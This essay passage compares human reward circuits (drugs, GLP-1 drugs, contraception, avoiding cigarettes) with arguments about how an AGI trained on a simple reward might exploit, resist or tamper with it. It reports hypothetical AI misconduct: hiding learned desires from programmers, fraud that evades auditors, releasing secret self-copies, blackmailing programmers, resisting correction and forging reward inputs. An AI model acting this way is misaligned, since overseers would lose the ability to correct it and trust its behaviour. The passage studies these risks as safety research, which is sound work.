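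An ordinary reward stops teaching once the evaluator expects it. The neuroscientist David Redish proposed in 2004 that a drug keeps teaching, because it raises dopamine directly, however well the evaluator predicted it. In his model the error can never fall below the drug's own contribution, $D$:

$$\delta = \max\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) + D,\; D\,]$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and $D = 1$, each dose adds at least 0.1 to the value of the situation that led to it. The bakery counter's value levels off at 10, but the value of a dealer's street corner would pass 10 after about a hundred doses and keep rising.

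The model also implies that cocaine should never produce blocking, because there is always some error left to learn from. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in rats in 2007, but they did find blocking. The evaluator can apparently learn to predict cocaine's effect to some extent, so a value that rises forever can't fully explain addiction.

The United Nations estimated that 292 million people used drugs other than alcohol and tobacco in 2022, and that 64 million had a drug use disorder. In an American survey from the early 1990s, 32% of people who had ever used tobacco had become dependent on it, compared with 23% for heroin, 17% for cocaine and 15% for alcohol. In most people who take a drug, other motives therefore stay strong enough to prevent dependence, but in a large minority they don't.

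Surroundings also matter. The sociologist Lee Robins found that about a fifth of American soldiers in Vietnam became addicted to narcotics, but only about 5% of those men were addicted again in their first year at home. The drugs had the same effect on the innate circuit in both countries, so that effect can't explain the difference.

Some patients alter their drives without meaning to. People with Parkinson's disease take drugs that replace or imitate dopamine to move more easily, and some then develop compulsions. *A qualitative study exploring the clinical phenomenology and impact of hypersexuality* lists pathological gambling as the most common. Estimates of compulsive sexual behaviour among patients vary from 1.9% to 22.8%, partly because researchers have no validated questionnaire for it.

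Electrical stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, another treatment for Parkinson's disease, can also change how much patients gamble. *Emerging Interventions in Behavioral Addictions* describes six patients who stopped gambling after it, although two then became manic and gambled more, and three relapsed for a time while depressed. In other patients, gambling began or worsened after stimulation. None of this evidence comes from controlled trials. Still, it is hard to explain why a pill for stiffness would make a careful adult start gambling unless the dopamine system strongly influences what people want.

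### Sweeteners and appetite drugs

The tongue's sweetness receptor responds to sucralose, which is about 600 times as sweet as sugar and supplies almost no calories. In American dietary surveys from 2009 to 2012, 41% of adults reported consuming low-calorie sweeteners.

Artificial sweeteners taste sweet but don't produce the full reward of sugar, because the body also detects sugar in the gut. In 2020, Hwei-Ee Tan, Charles Zuker and colleagues let mice choose between sugar water and water with an artificial sweetener. The mice drank both at first, but within two days they drank almost nothing but the sugar water. Mice without working sweetness receptors also learned to prefer sugar. Cells in the gut detect it and signal the brainstem through the vagus nerve.

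Non-sugar sweeteners have a modest effect on energy balance in people. A World Health Organization (WHO) review of trials found that people who used them ended up about 0.7 kg lighter than those who didn't, and in 2023 the WHO advised against relying on them for weight control.

Ordinary junk food is a bigger departure, although it involves no false signal, since the food contains real energy and the sensors detect it correctly. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a taste for sugar and fat once led people to eat healthily, until technology gave them Oreos and Doritos. The drive has no rule for a world where such food is easy to get. About 16% of the world's adults were obese in 2022.

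People can alter their fullness signals with GLP-1 drugs. GLP-1 is a hormone that the gut releases after a meal, and it contributes to fullness partly through receptors in the brainstem and hypothalamus. The natural hormone breaks down within minutes, but semaglutide, which imitates it, has a half-life of about a week. In a 2021 trial with 1,961 adults, John Wilding and colleagues found that people on semaglutide lost 14.9% of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2.4% on placebo. A year after the injections stopped, participants had regained two-thirds of the weight they had lost. In a November 2025 poll by the health research group KFF, 12% of American adults said they were taking a GLP-1 drug.

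These figures are evidence that the innate circuit is strong and that people can influence it. The placebo group also wanted to lose weight and received advice on diet and exercise, but their weight changed very little. The treated group's long-term plans prevailed over hunger only because they changed the circuit's inputs, and their old appetite returned when they stopped treatment.

### Contraception and evolution's aim

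A condom prevents pregnancy but leaves the reward for sex in place. The pill does alter an input, since its hormones act on the hypothalamus and pituitary to prevent ovulation, but people generally take it for that effect and not to change their desires. The United Nations estimated that 922 million of the world's 1.9 billion women aged 15 to 49 used contraception in 2019. Average global fertility has fallen from about five children per woman in the 1960s to fewer than 2.3. South Korea's rate in 2024 was 0.75, just over a third of the rate needed to keep a population stable.

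Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that people have done extremely well by evolutionary standards. He puts their success at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species, and notes that condom-like devices are at least 5,000 years old. Readers objected that natural selection favours genes that become more common than their rivals, whatever happens to the total number. By that measure people knowingly fail, because they could have far more children than they do.

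People also limited how many children they raised before contraception. In 1984, anthropologists recorded that 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, ended in infanticide. For children to survive, people have always needed a desire to raise them as well as a sex drive, and that desire has always competed with others.

Cannell is right about the numbers so far, and his critics are right that people don't pursue genetic fitness. But their dispute is about the gap between what evolution selected for and what people's drives reward, which corresponds to the gap between what a designer intends and what the reward function rewards. Someone on the pill still finds sex rewarding, and may avoid pregnancy for comfort or standing, which are also rewarding. The reward circuit may still be in control in that case, even though the designer's intention has not been met.

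### Never trying the cigarette

People can also protect their desires by keeping an input away from the circuit. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he calls this *deliberate incomplete exploration*, where an agent avoids a situation because it foresees that the reward there would change what it wants. The precaution is sensible, given that Max Birge and colleagues combined surveys of more than 215,000 people in 2018 and estimated that 69% of those who try one cigarette go on to smoke daily, at least for a while.

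The method works because reading about a reward changes the evaluator much less than receiving it does. Byrnes expects cocaine would give him very intense feelings, yet the thought of taking it leaves him mostly unmoved. His current evaluator, which no dose has trained, associates the plan with an addiction that would spoil other things he values. A description of cocaine refers to a feeling the evaluator has never scored, whereas the newcomer who reads a notice on the bakery door learns that a familiar plan no longer ends in a bun.

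Culture can warn people about addictive rewards before they try them. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and under 12% did in 2022, although their innate reward circuits can hardly have changed. The warning has to come early, since nearly nine in ten daily smokers first tried a cigarette by age 18.

In deliberate incomplete exploration, a person avoids an experience, so the circuit never corrects the evaluator's wrong forecast of the reward. Whether that is good depends on the desires it preserves. A drinker who avoids a clinic because treatment might make him want to stop drinking is using the same method as Byrnes. Byrnes makes the same point about an AGI, which could use this method to protect motives that its programmers like or ones they would want to correct.

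### Whether the drives still steer

Human behavior suggests that a small reward circuit can keep control of a much larger learned evaluator. The brain's learning subsystem has enabled people to invent calculus and build rockets, yet they still work for food, comfort, company and admiration. Byrnes also treats kind people, some of them very clever and ambitious, as proof that a learned mind can come to care about others, though he doesn't claim that this is common.

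A reader asked Byrnes why a mathematician would refuse a drug that produced the feeling of having solved a great problem. Byrnes guessed that the solution appeals because it satisfies curiosity and wins admiration. A pill that offers only a cocaine-like thrill would do neither, so an evaluator trained by those drives would have no basis for rating it highly. This explanation ties abstract ambitions to innate rewards, but it is flexible enough to fit nearly any ambition.

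Comparing people gives a rough test of whether intelligence weakens the influence of innate drives. James White and David Batty followed almost 8,000 people born in Britain in 1970. Women who had scored in the top third on intelligence tests at age five were more than twice as likely as those in the bottom third to have used cannabis or cocaine in the year before they turned 30. Other studies have found that high scorers smoke less. Intelligence evidently doesn't stop people from wanting to alter their rewards, but it may help them avoid some of the worst trade-offs between pleasure and harm. The test is limited because people differ in intelligence much less than a person would differ from a superintelligent machine.

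The argument has a serious weakness because people can't easily edit their own brains. As Byrnes says, brain surgery is much harder than changing an AI's code. An AGI might adjust its own learning rates, build a successor with different ones, or inspect each change to its desires and undo those it disliked. Humans are therefore mostly an existence proof for a learner with poor access to its reward circuit. A few people have had better access, through an electrode and a dial, and their behavior ranged from restraint to tampering with the stimulator, as one woman did.

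People have also had little time to use the access they have to the inputs to their drives. They have made alcohol for at least 9,000 years, but the hypodermic syringe dates from the 1850s, saccharin from 1879, the contraceptive pill from 1960 and semaglutide for weight loss from 2021. Everything since the syringe falls within the last 0.06% of the species' roughly 300,000 years. Stability before then is weak evidence about a system that could redesign its own rewards.

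People also restrain one another. Doctors control access to opioids, the police punish theft, and nobody is powerful enough to ignore everyone else for long. Byrnes accepts that such incentives explain much good behaviour. Some of the control attributed to the innate circuit in humans may therefore come from other people, and an AGI with no equals in power would not face those incentives.

Nobody can separate these influences properly, because there is only one such species and no control group of people with simpler drives or editable brains. The sample is also biased, as Cannell acknowledges, since a species whose intelligence had led it to stop reproducing wouldn't be here to study the question. He answers that there are no ruins of intelligent dinosaurs, but the absence of traces on Earth doesn't show that such failures are unlikely.

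### Culture and innate instinct

Beren Millidge, who led the work on Reward Bases, doubts that innate instincts produce most of human morality. In a comment on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he argues that people's world models absorb much of it from culture, and that deliberate reasoning then extends it. His example is utilitarianism, which asks people to weigh everyone's welfare equally. Very few people thought this way before the 18th century, but some now feel its demands viscerally. He adds that instinctive compassion didn't stop people from accepting slavery, even when they saw slaves suffer every day. This is generally true, but he overstates how universal the acceptance was, since Gregory of Nyssa condemned slavery in the fourth century and enslaved people didn't need to be persuaded that it was wrong.

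Millidge thinks innate rewards dominate when people lack food or warmth and become sparse once they have enough. People then plan largely by asking what they should do, and they have learned the answer from those around them. Byrnes disagrees that innate rewards become sparse, because a person who is warm and well fed still wants to impress friends, a desire he puts in the same category as hunger. He thinks people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to, and that they especially copy people they regard as high-status. He also observes that moral movements draw on feelings people already have, such as compassion, spite or righteous anger, and don't form around arbitrary goals.

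High-functioning sociopaths know the moral rules but aren't moved by them, which suggests, as Byrnes argues, that culture needs certain drives before it can motivate anyone. But values can change while the drives stay the same. Britain ran a vast slave trade in the 1780s and banned it in 1807, much too quickly for the innate circuits to have evolved. Byrnes allows that the drives may not determine people's eventual morality. An AGI with an exact copy of the human drives, including the compassion that he hopes to learn from for AGI design, could therefore develop very different values depending on whom it learned from and admired.

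## Arguments about how a capable agent would exploit, resist or alter its reward signal

An AGI with better access to its reward circuit than people have to theirs might rewrite its reward code, fake the inputs to that code, or stop its own desires from changing. The reasons to expect this are mainly theoretical, and the arguments don't all describe the same kind of agent.

Byrnes's bank-balance drive is a convenient test of these arguments. Suppose a company builds a brain-like AGI to trade on its behalf. Every night a short program checks the company's bank balance and gives the AGI a reward equal to the day's increase in dollars. The programmers want the AGI to make its profits by trading honestly, and for the first few months it does.

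### Too much training or too little

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes distinguishes learning that changes beliefs from learning that changes desires, and calls the second kind *sculpting*. For example, hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala changes what someone knows but not what they want, whereas trying a new activity and enjoying it gives them a new desire.

*Over-sculpting* makes the desires fit the reward too closely:

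1. The reward function gives high scores to some things that its designers would hate.
2. Learning keeps bringing the agent's desires closer to the reward function.
3. The agent is capable enough to find those things and do them.
4. Therefore, the longer it learns, the more it will want to exploit the reward function's flaws.

Suppose trading earns the company $2,000 a day and the AGI discounts the future by a factor of 0.99 a day. An accurate evaluator then scores the whole future of the trading business at $200,000. The AGI considers borrowing $1 million and repaying $1.05 million a year later. The loan raises the balance by $1 million at once, while the repayment, discounted over 365 days, subtracts only about $27,000 from the score. The loan therefore adds about $973,000 to the score, although it costs the company $50,000 in interest. This score is accurate, because the program really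 will issue those rewards. The AGI may not need to have borrowed before to favor the plan, since it has already learned to like jumps in the balance.

The programmers could subtract debts from the reward, but selling the company's warehouse would still raise the balance. Byrnes compares the pressure to exploit such gaps to a river making its way to the sea. He expects the learning algorithm to find some way to raise the balance that the programmers didn't think of.

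*Under-sculpting* is the opposite problem. If the programmers stop updating the AGI's desires after three months, while it still behaves well, it keeps whatever desires it has by then. It might like profits, but also large trades or green figures on a screen, depending on what happened to come early in training. Byrnes calls this path-dependence. He worries more that desires refer to learned concepts, which shift as the system keeps learning. Suppose the AGI likes "profit for the company", and the company later dissolves and passes its assets to a trust that the AGI manages. A person unsure whether the trust's profits counted would think it over and see how they felt, but an AGI with frozen desires could rely only on its old associations.

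Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because a term such as "human flourishing" is partly a synonym for "good". When people ask whether a strange future counts as flourishing, they consult their own reactions, so the concept seems to extend sensibly to new cases. An AGI without human social instincts wouldn't have those reactions to consult. Millidge objected that language models such as Claude already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions from their training. Byrnes replied that he might have been thinking about this wrongly, though he doesn't expect AGI to learn by imitating people as language models do.

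Stopping training early often works in ordinary machine learning because a model learns the general pattern before the noise. Byrnes doubts that an AGI would learn desires in this order, so there may be no good moment to freeze them. "Don't mislead people" isn't obviously simpler than "don't get caught misleading people", and he expects an AGI to learn to avoid getting caught first, because people react immediately when they catch it. One reader added that an agent can have both problems at once, since the trading AGI might learn to love loans before the programmers freeze its desires and still misjudge what counts as profit afterwards.

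The weakest premise is that learning keeps closing the gap between the agent's values and its reward. In the 2007 PVLV model, a learned value can outlast its reward. People also avoid cigarettes so that the reward won't reshape their desires. A real agent would probably have some desires that fit the reward too closely and others that no longer fit it.

The difference in size matters only indirectly here. AlphaZero's reward function is tiny compared with its network but has no flaw to exploit. Doubling the length of the bank program wouldn't help if it still left out the warehouse. But a short program can list few exceptions, while a large learning subsystem can find many plans that nobody listed.

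### Learning not to get caught

A company might hire an auditor to penalise the AGI for fraud. Byrnes (2025) argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* that this would teach the AGI the wrong lesson. He calls a reward function *behaviorist* if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. The term comes from the school of psychology that avoided talk of thoughts and feelings. The bank program is behaviorist, as is almost every reward function in reinforcement learning research. It would still be behaviorist with an auditor, because the auditor sees only what the AGI does.

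1. The AGI can learn to follow rules only by sometimes breaking them and receiving a penalty.
2. The penalty comes only when somebody notices.
3. "Don't get caught breaking rules" therefore predicts the rewards better than "don't break rules".
4. The evaluator learns whatever predicts the rewards best.
5. Therefore, the AGI comes to like breaking rules when nobody will notice.

Suppose a fraudulent trade earns 10 points if the auditor misses it and loses 100 if the auditor catches it, and the auditor catches one in five. Fraud then loses 12 points on average, so an evaluator that treats all frauds alike learns to avoid them. But suppose half the frauds leave a paper trail, and the auditor catches 39% of those and only 1% of the rest. Frauds with a trail lose about 33 points on average, while frauds without one gain about 9. An evaluator that can tell the two kinds apart learns to assign a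 positive value to frauds without a trail.

In this argument, the size of the learned evaluator matters because crude deterrence works only on one too simple to represent a paper trail.

Byrnes answers eight objections. One is that programmers could set traps, known as honeypots, and punish the AGI for falling into them. He replies that a prisoner who has suffered for several failed escapes doesn't stay in his cell when the guards are dead, the door is open and a bus is waiting outside. Punishment taught him which attempts fail, but he still wants to leave. Another objection is that learning favours simple rules, and "follow the rules" is simpler than the same rule with an exception. Byrnes replies that game-playing programs can already learn that touching a ghost in *Pac-Man* is bad except when the ghost turns blue.

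Byrnes's step from small frauds to large ambitions is harder to defend. His main example is an AGI that wants to release a secret copy of itself onto the internet to gather money and power by any means. The trading AGI's copy could pay stolen money into the account or blackmail the programmers. He compares the AGI to a child who gets a thrill from climbing a play structure and then sincerely wants to go to outer space. Stopping the child from reaching space is easy, but preventing the wish would mean preventing every climb. Byrnes claims only that the AGI would want to escape if it were sure of getting away with it, and leaves open whether it would ever get the chance.

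One reader thought this showed only that the failure might happen, not that behaviorist rewards are doomed. The reader argued that rewards cover a limited period after an action, so training would favour seizing power only if doing so brought reward within that period. Byrnes answered that people plan far beyond any reward they have received, and gave the example of his ten-year-old, who has a career plan covering the next 30 years.

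The reader also argued that AI systems monitoring the AGI don't have to be perfect, as long as the AGI can't systematically exploit their mistakes. Byrnes rewrote part of his post in response. He accepted that such monitors might keep an AGI from going far wrong, but maintained that any imperfect monitor still trains the AGI to avoid getting caught.

The fraud example supports the reader here. If the penalty were 1,000 points and the auditor caught 2% of every kind of fraud, each kind would lose about 10 points on average, and the AGI would have no reason to like any of them. Byrnes's conclusion requires both imperfect detection and some kind of rule-breaking that the AGI can recognise in advance and that its overseers nearly always miss. A more capable AGI is more likely to find one.

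Byrnes thinks people partly escape this problem because some of their rewards depend on what they are thinking. He imagines an all-powerful being who offers him worse and worse bargains that nobody else will know about. On the first day, he can press a button that puts a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and saves 100,000 people from HIV. By the tenth day, the button destroys a planet of billions of happy aliens and gives his spouse a bubble tea. He would refuse, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant in itself.

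Another reader pointed out that an imperfect detector of thoughts has the same weakness as an imperfect detector of fraud, because an AGI could learn to produce whatever inner signs the detector rewards. Byrnes partly agreed. He thinks curiosity, which also rewards something in the mind, makes an AGI harder to align.

### Protecting aims from correction

Suppose the trading AGI has come to care how much money will be in the account ten years from now. It understands that changing its desires would change what it does, and it has some influence over how they are updated. Letting the programmers change those desires would then be a bad plan by its present standards, so it will favour plans that prevent the change.

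Byrnes compares an agent that protects its present goals to a man leading a long and successful campaign for nuclear disarmament. Someone offers the man a drug or a meditation course that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is, and he refuses because his campaign would suffer. This is an example of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that many of the same intermediate goals are useful for very different final goals. An AGI whose goal is to cure cancer and one whose goal is a large bank balance would both benefit from staying switched on, gaining influence and keeping their present goals.

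In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes explains how an agent that can plan around its programmers could defeat their normal way of fixing mistakes, which is to train the agent, watch what it does, change the reward if they dislike the result, and try again. An AGI that expects the programmers to remove its liking for loans could hide it until they can no longer interfere, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch.

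The reward circuit also responds too late to prevent this. As Byrnes points out in *Reward Function Design* (2025), the learned evaluator judges a plan before the agent acts, and the reward corrects the evaluator only afterwards. That is soon enough if the plan was a bad trade, but too late if it was to copy the AGI to another computer or rewrite the reward program.

People sometimes use their evaluations to change their rewards. A person with an alcohol problem may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and a person addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the drugs' effects. The patient sees this as a success, but to a programmer who wrote the reward function, it would look like an agent escaping correction.

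Byrnes calls the protection of existing aims "a very strong default" but warns against treating it as inevitable. An agent may have other desires that lead it to accept or even seek a change in its aims. People distrust brainwashing, but they often welcome the way their desires change with age and call it wisdom, though cynics might say they are only making the best of something they can't prevent.

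In a discussion of his 2020 post *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*, he said he would vow to alter his brain if making the world better ever stopped feeling fulfilling to him, but he wouldn't mind if he stopped enjoying chocolate. He suggested that people protect goals about the outside world more than goals that mainly affect themselves, though he wasn't sure this was the right distinction.

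A reader of his later work on sculpting thought people are a poor guide here, because they don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them. The reader also argued that an agent has no reason to preserve a dislike tied to the present moment. Someone who hates the smell of a passage on the way to work will happily wear a mask, and an AGI that merely found it unpleasant to deceive its programmers might likewise look for a way to stop feeling that way. The reader added that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, had looked for a design that would stay open to correction and had not found one.

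This argument conflicts with the one about over-sculpting, because an AGI that protects its desire for honest profits won't let the reward teach it to love loans. Byrnes describes a dangerous handoff, in which the AGI at first can't interfere with its own training and later can, but must not want to. Nobody knows whether a given AGI would learn to exploit its reward before it learned to resist correction.

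This argument hardly depends on the difference in size, because a fairly simple agent with a long-term aim, an administrator's password and some understanding of its own training would have the same reason to block an update. More intelligence would help it see that reason and act on it.

### Correction while running and correction by search

Byrnes calls his AGI a *steered optimizer*. It makes plans to reach goals while a separate part watches it and sends signals that change those goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, had described a different case, in which an outer process searches for an algorithm that scores well, and the algorithm it finds may itself plan towards goals that nobody wrote. They call such an algorithm a *mesa-optimizer*.

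| | Steered optimizer | Mesa-optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the planning algorithm | Programmers write it | The outer search finds it |
| When correction comes | While the agent runs | After the search scores a run |
| Number of runs | One very long run, or a few | Perhaps millions |
| What programmers know about its goals | They designed it to form goals from the signals, but can't read its current goals by default | They don't know its goals by default |

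Byrnes expects engineers to prefer steering if an agent needs years to learn about the world, because a search that made one adjustment per lifetime would take far too long. Both processes apply to people, since evolution searched for the design of the human brain and the steering subsystem corrects each brain during its life. Contraception shows how far people can depart from what evolution selected for. Avoiding cigarettes shows how they can avoid steering, and only this kind of evidence bears directly on whether a reward circuit keeps control of its own learner.

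One reader suggested that a misaligned steered optimizer would be in more of a hurry than a mesa-optimizer that has finished training. Every new signal might change its goals, so it would want to remove the steering as soon as possible, and might make a clumsy attempt that its programmers noticed. Byrnes thought that would be lucky but wouldn't rely on it, because the AGI might not work out what the steering signals were until it was already a skilled planner.

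### When an agent has a reason to tamper

Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues made the reasoning about tampering more exact in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They draw diagrams in which arrows show what affects what. In a simplified version of their notation, the reward at time $t$ is

$$r_t = R(o_t;\,\theta_t)$$

where $o_t$ is what the reward program receives from its sensors and $\theta_t$ stands for the program's current settings. For the trading AGI, there are three routes from an action to the reward:

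- action → account balance → bank's report → reward
- action → bank's report → reward
- action → program's settings → reward

The programmers intended the AGI to act only through the balance, but it could also forge the bank's report or rewrite the program. An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to its goal only if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to whatever it is maximising. Such a chain makes a reason possible, but tampering may still not benefit the agent, because forging a report might lose it more than it gains.

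Everitt and colleagues found that the incentive to change the program depends on how the agent scores the future.

| How the agent scores future events | Rewriting the program to pay more | A correction by the programmers |
|---|---|---|
| By the rewards the program will actually issue, even after changes | Attractive | Unwelcome if it lowers future rewards |
| By today's program, while expecting its later self to follow any new one | Unattractive, because its later self would pursue something else | Unwelcome for the same reason |
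| By today's program, while planning as if its later self will follow today's program too | No benefit | No reason to resist |

Under any of these choices, the agent still has a reason to forge the bank's report, because today's program would reward a false balance the same as a true one.

Byrnes's design is closest to the agent in the middle row, with the learned evaluator in place of the program. An AGI with this design judges plans by its present evaluations and can foresee that they will change, so it would tend to resist those changes instead of seeking the highest possible reward. If the evaluator came to value the reward signal itself, the AGI would behave more like the agent in the top row.

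Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne focus on that possibility in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two explanations of what its reward is, the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If that produces a reward of 1, the agent learns that it can get more reward by controlling what the camera sees than by improving the world. It would then have a reason to use ever more resources to keep anyone from moving the paper.

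Cohen and colleagues assume that the agent forms hypotheses at least as well as a person and plans rationally about what is worth finding out. They assume that it has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation its designers hoped for, and that it gives up little by running the test with the paper. They also assume that it has enough ways of acting to interfere with the camera and can outwit less capable opponents who try to stop it. They conclude that such an agent would probably tamper, with catastrophic results.

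Because the box is never wrong, this argument requires neither a flawed judgment of what is good nor a small circuit to make that judgment. A reward model with a trillion parameters would be just as exposed if its output reached the agent through something the agent could interfere with. The risk depends on what the agent can reach and whether it is more capable than the people guarding the camera.

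The argument is weaker for a brain-like AGI, which would try the paper only if its current evaluator favoured the test, and might avoid the test to protect what it currently wants. But an agent doesn't need long-term goals to tamper with its reward. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers agents that care only about reward within a single training episode. He thinks it plausible that even they would try to seize control of the reward process if doing so brought them more reward within the episode.

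### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, questions whether trained agents pursue reward at all. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), he argues that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, but need not make the agent want reward. The trading AGI is rewarded after successful trades, which strengthens its thoughts about prices and customers. It has never rewritten its reward program, so no reward has strengthened the thought of doing so. If it later saw that rewriting the program would make it lose interest in trading, it would have a reason to leave the program alone.

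One reply, from Byrnes's analysis, is that whatever rewards an agent has received are consistent with an evaluator that values reward itself, so experience alone can't rule that desire out. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that seeking reward is a simple goal that needs no extra reasoning to connect it with success in training. The goal "get reward" applies in every situation, while "make good trades" earns reward only in situations that involve trades.

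*Physics of RL* examines this difference in a mathematical toy model that compares reasoning about how to get reward with behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. More varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to win, and enough variety can make it dominate even if it was very rare at the start. A model this simple shows that training could select for reward-seeking, but not how often it does. Still, an AGI that kept learning throughout a long deployment would have very varied training.

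The brain-like design is also more prone to seeking reward than the agents Turner mainly had in mind, because it chooses plans by their forecast reward. This is close to pursuing reward itself, but not the same, because the evaluator attaches its scores to trades, balances and other things that have preceded reward. A plan to seize the reward signal might resemble none of these, so the evaluator might not score it highly.

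If Turner is right, the magic-box argument is much weaker, and so is the claim that more training inevitably leads an agent to exploit every flaw. The argument about not getting caught still applies because, as Byrnes says, it doesn't require the AGI to want reward. An AGI that only wanted to write a great scientific paper could use a secret copy of itself to run more experiments or hire ghostwriters. The argument about protecting aims becomes stronger, since an AGI that cares about trading and not about reward has a reason to keep the reward from changing that aim.

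A reader of Byrnes's work suggested that an agent could treat reward as evidence about what is valuable, much as it treats sight as evidence about what is in front of it. It would then have to allow for error in the signal, and might hesitate before doing anything irreversible. Standard reinforcement learning doesn't include this kind of doubt, so a designer would have to add it.

### Hawkins's objection

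In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins argues that a machine that copied only the cortex, the brain's learning subsystem, would have no goals of its own, so it wouldn't want to escape or take over. *A new theory of intelligence*, Chace's review of the book, quotes him as saying that machines won't have human-like drives "unless we purposely put them there".

Chace isn't reassured. He answers, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that an intelligent machine with no goals would be rather pointless, and that a machine with any goal would derive others from it, such as continuing to exist and acquiring resources. Byrnes similarly replies that whether a cortex would be safe by itself matters little if developers intend to attach a reward function to it, and that the safety of the combination depends on what they attach.

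Chace goes too far in calling a machine without goals pointless. A system that only predicted prices could be very useful to a trading company, and language models have learned a great deal by predicting text. But a company that wants the AGI to make the trades itself has to give it a way to prefer some outcomes to others. The bank program does that in a few lines, and the AGI gets its interest in loans from those lines, whatever the size of its learning subsystem.

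## Experiments with artificial agents trained on simple or weak reward signals

Nobody has built the trading AGI, but researchers have trained many smaller agents on rewards that a few lines of code can compute. They have also trained language models on judgments from graders weaker than the models. The results show how often such systems misjudge their reward and how often they earn it in ways nobody wanted.

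### How often learned critics go wrong

Agents that learn to play Atari games have roughly the two-part structure. The reward is the change in the game's score, which a short program can read. A much larger neural network learns to estimate the reward each possible move should bring. The usual training method also has all three elements of the deadly triad. The off-policy experience comes from replaying stored records of earlier play.

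For *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, the DeepMind researchers trained agents on 57 games with 336 combinations of settings, three times each. They capped every reward at 1 and used a discount of 0.99, so no situation could truly be worth more than 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. Any higher score had to be wrong. With plain Q-learning, which bootstraps from whichever next move looks best, 61% of runs produced impossible scores. The rate depended on the settings:

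| Setting | Share of plain Q-learning runs with impossible scores |
|---|---|
| Bootstrapping after 1 step → after 10 steps | 94% → 21% |
| Small network → larger network | 53% → 67% |
| Even replay of memories → replay that strongly favours surprising ones | 52% → 77% |

The scores did not grow without limit in any run, but they often passed a million before falling back below 100. The researchers reproduced this pattern in a two-state example similar to the one with the bakery. The scores diverged when the example had one adjustable weight, but with a second weight they rose sharply at first and then settled at the correct value of zero. The one-weight example therefore probably overstates the danger for a network with many weights.

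Switching to Double Q-learning, which uses one set of weights to choose the next move and another to score it, did more to prevent impossible scores than shrinking the network. About 10% of Double Q-learning runs produced impossible scores, whatever the network's size. Larger networks also played best. Agents with impossible scores usually played poorly, but some played well with scores around 1,000, presumably because they still ranked the moves in roughly the right order. Inflated scores don't change which plan an agent chooses if every plan's score is inflated by the same amount.

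Plain Q-learning tends to inflate scores because it uses the highest of several uncertain estimates. Suppose two moves are both worth 5, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 4 or 6. The higher estimate is 6 three times out of four, so it averages 5.5. Bootstrapping then passes the extra half point back to the estimates for earlier situations.

Double Q-learning is supposed to prevent this overestimation, but its usual neural-network version checks a network's estimates against an older copy of the same network, which shares many of its errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that this version still overestimated future reward in 56 of 57 Atari games, all except *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the DeepMind agents had hardly scored. They trained two estimators on different samples of experience, which reduced the overestimation in 42 games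 and improved play in 47. When they used entirely separate networks for the two estimators, the agent often underestimated its reward instead, and its play improved less. So even when a game constantly provides the true score, a learned evaluator usually settles on forecasts that are somewhat wrong.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, trained simulated robots to move, using wide critics without the normalisation often used to keep a network's internal signals in a steady range. Nothing was wrong with the reward in any run, but in some runs the critic's error or its scores exploded, and the researchers stopped those runs. With four rounds of learning for every step the robot took, this happened in 31 of 64 runs for a two-legged walker and 11 of 32 for a four-legged "ant", but in none of 40 runs for three other bodies. The runs for each body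 differed only in their random starting point. In 30 of the 33 walker runs that reached the end, the scores were still rising.

Bu and colleagues call this a deliberate stress test. On the walker task, the scores of critics an eighth as wide, trained on smaller batches of memories, stayed within bounds even with 16 rounds of learning per step, though over a shorter run. Because both width and batch size changed, the comparison doesn't show that width caused the explosions. In a separate comparison, normalisation cut the number of exploding runs from 17 of 32 to none, but the robots with normalised critics walked less well by the end. The growth of the scores in the first 15,000 of 80,000 steps also helped predict which runs would explode soonest.

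Other studies report mixed effects of size. In *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most conventional critics got much worse when enlarged to 33 million and 139 million parameters, though critics with sparse, changing connections held up better. *TQL* (2026) also notes that larger value networks often perform worse. In transformers, the architecture behind language models, it traces this to a collapse in the attention mechanism. Its training method prevents the collapse and lets larger critics improve. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) found that small networks can hurt learning because they produce poor bootstrapping targets. Narrower critics learned well when a wide network supplied the targets.

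These results don't show that a larger evaluator always drifts further from its reward. A larger critic can tell more situations apart, which should reduce errors that spread from one situation to another, but the training methods that work for a small critic often fail for a large one. Whoever built a brain-like AGI would have to solve that problem anyway, because exploding scores would make the machine useless long before it became dangerous. Small, lasting errors are more worrying because the machine could still work well despite them.

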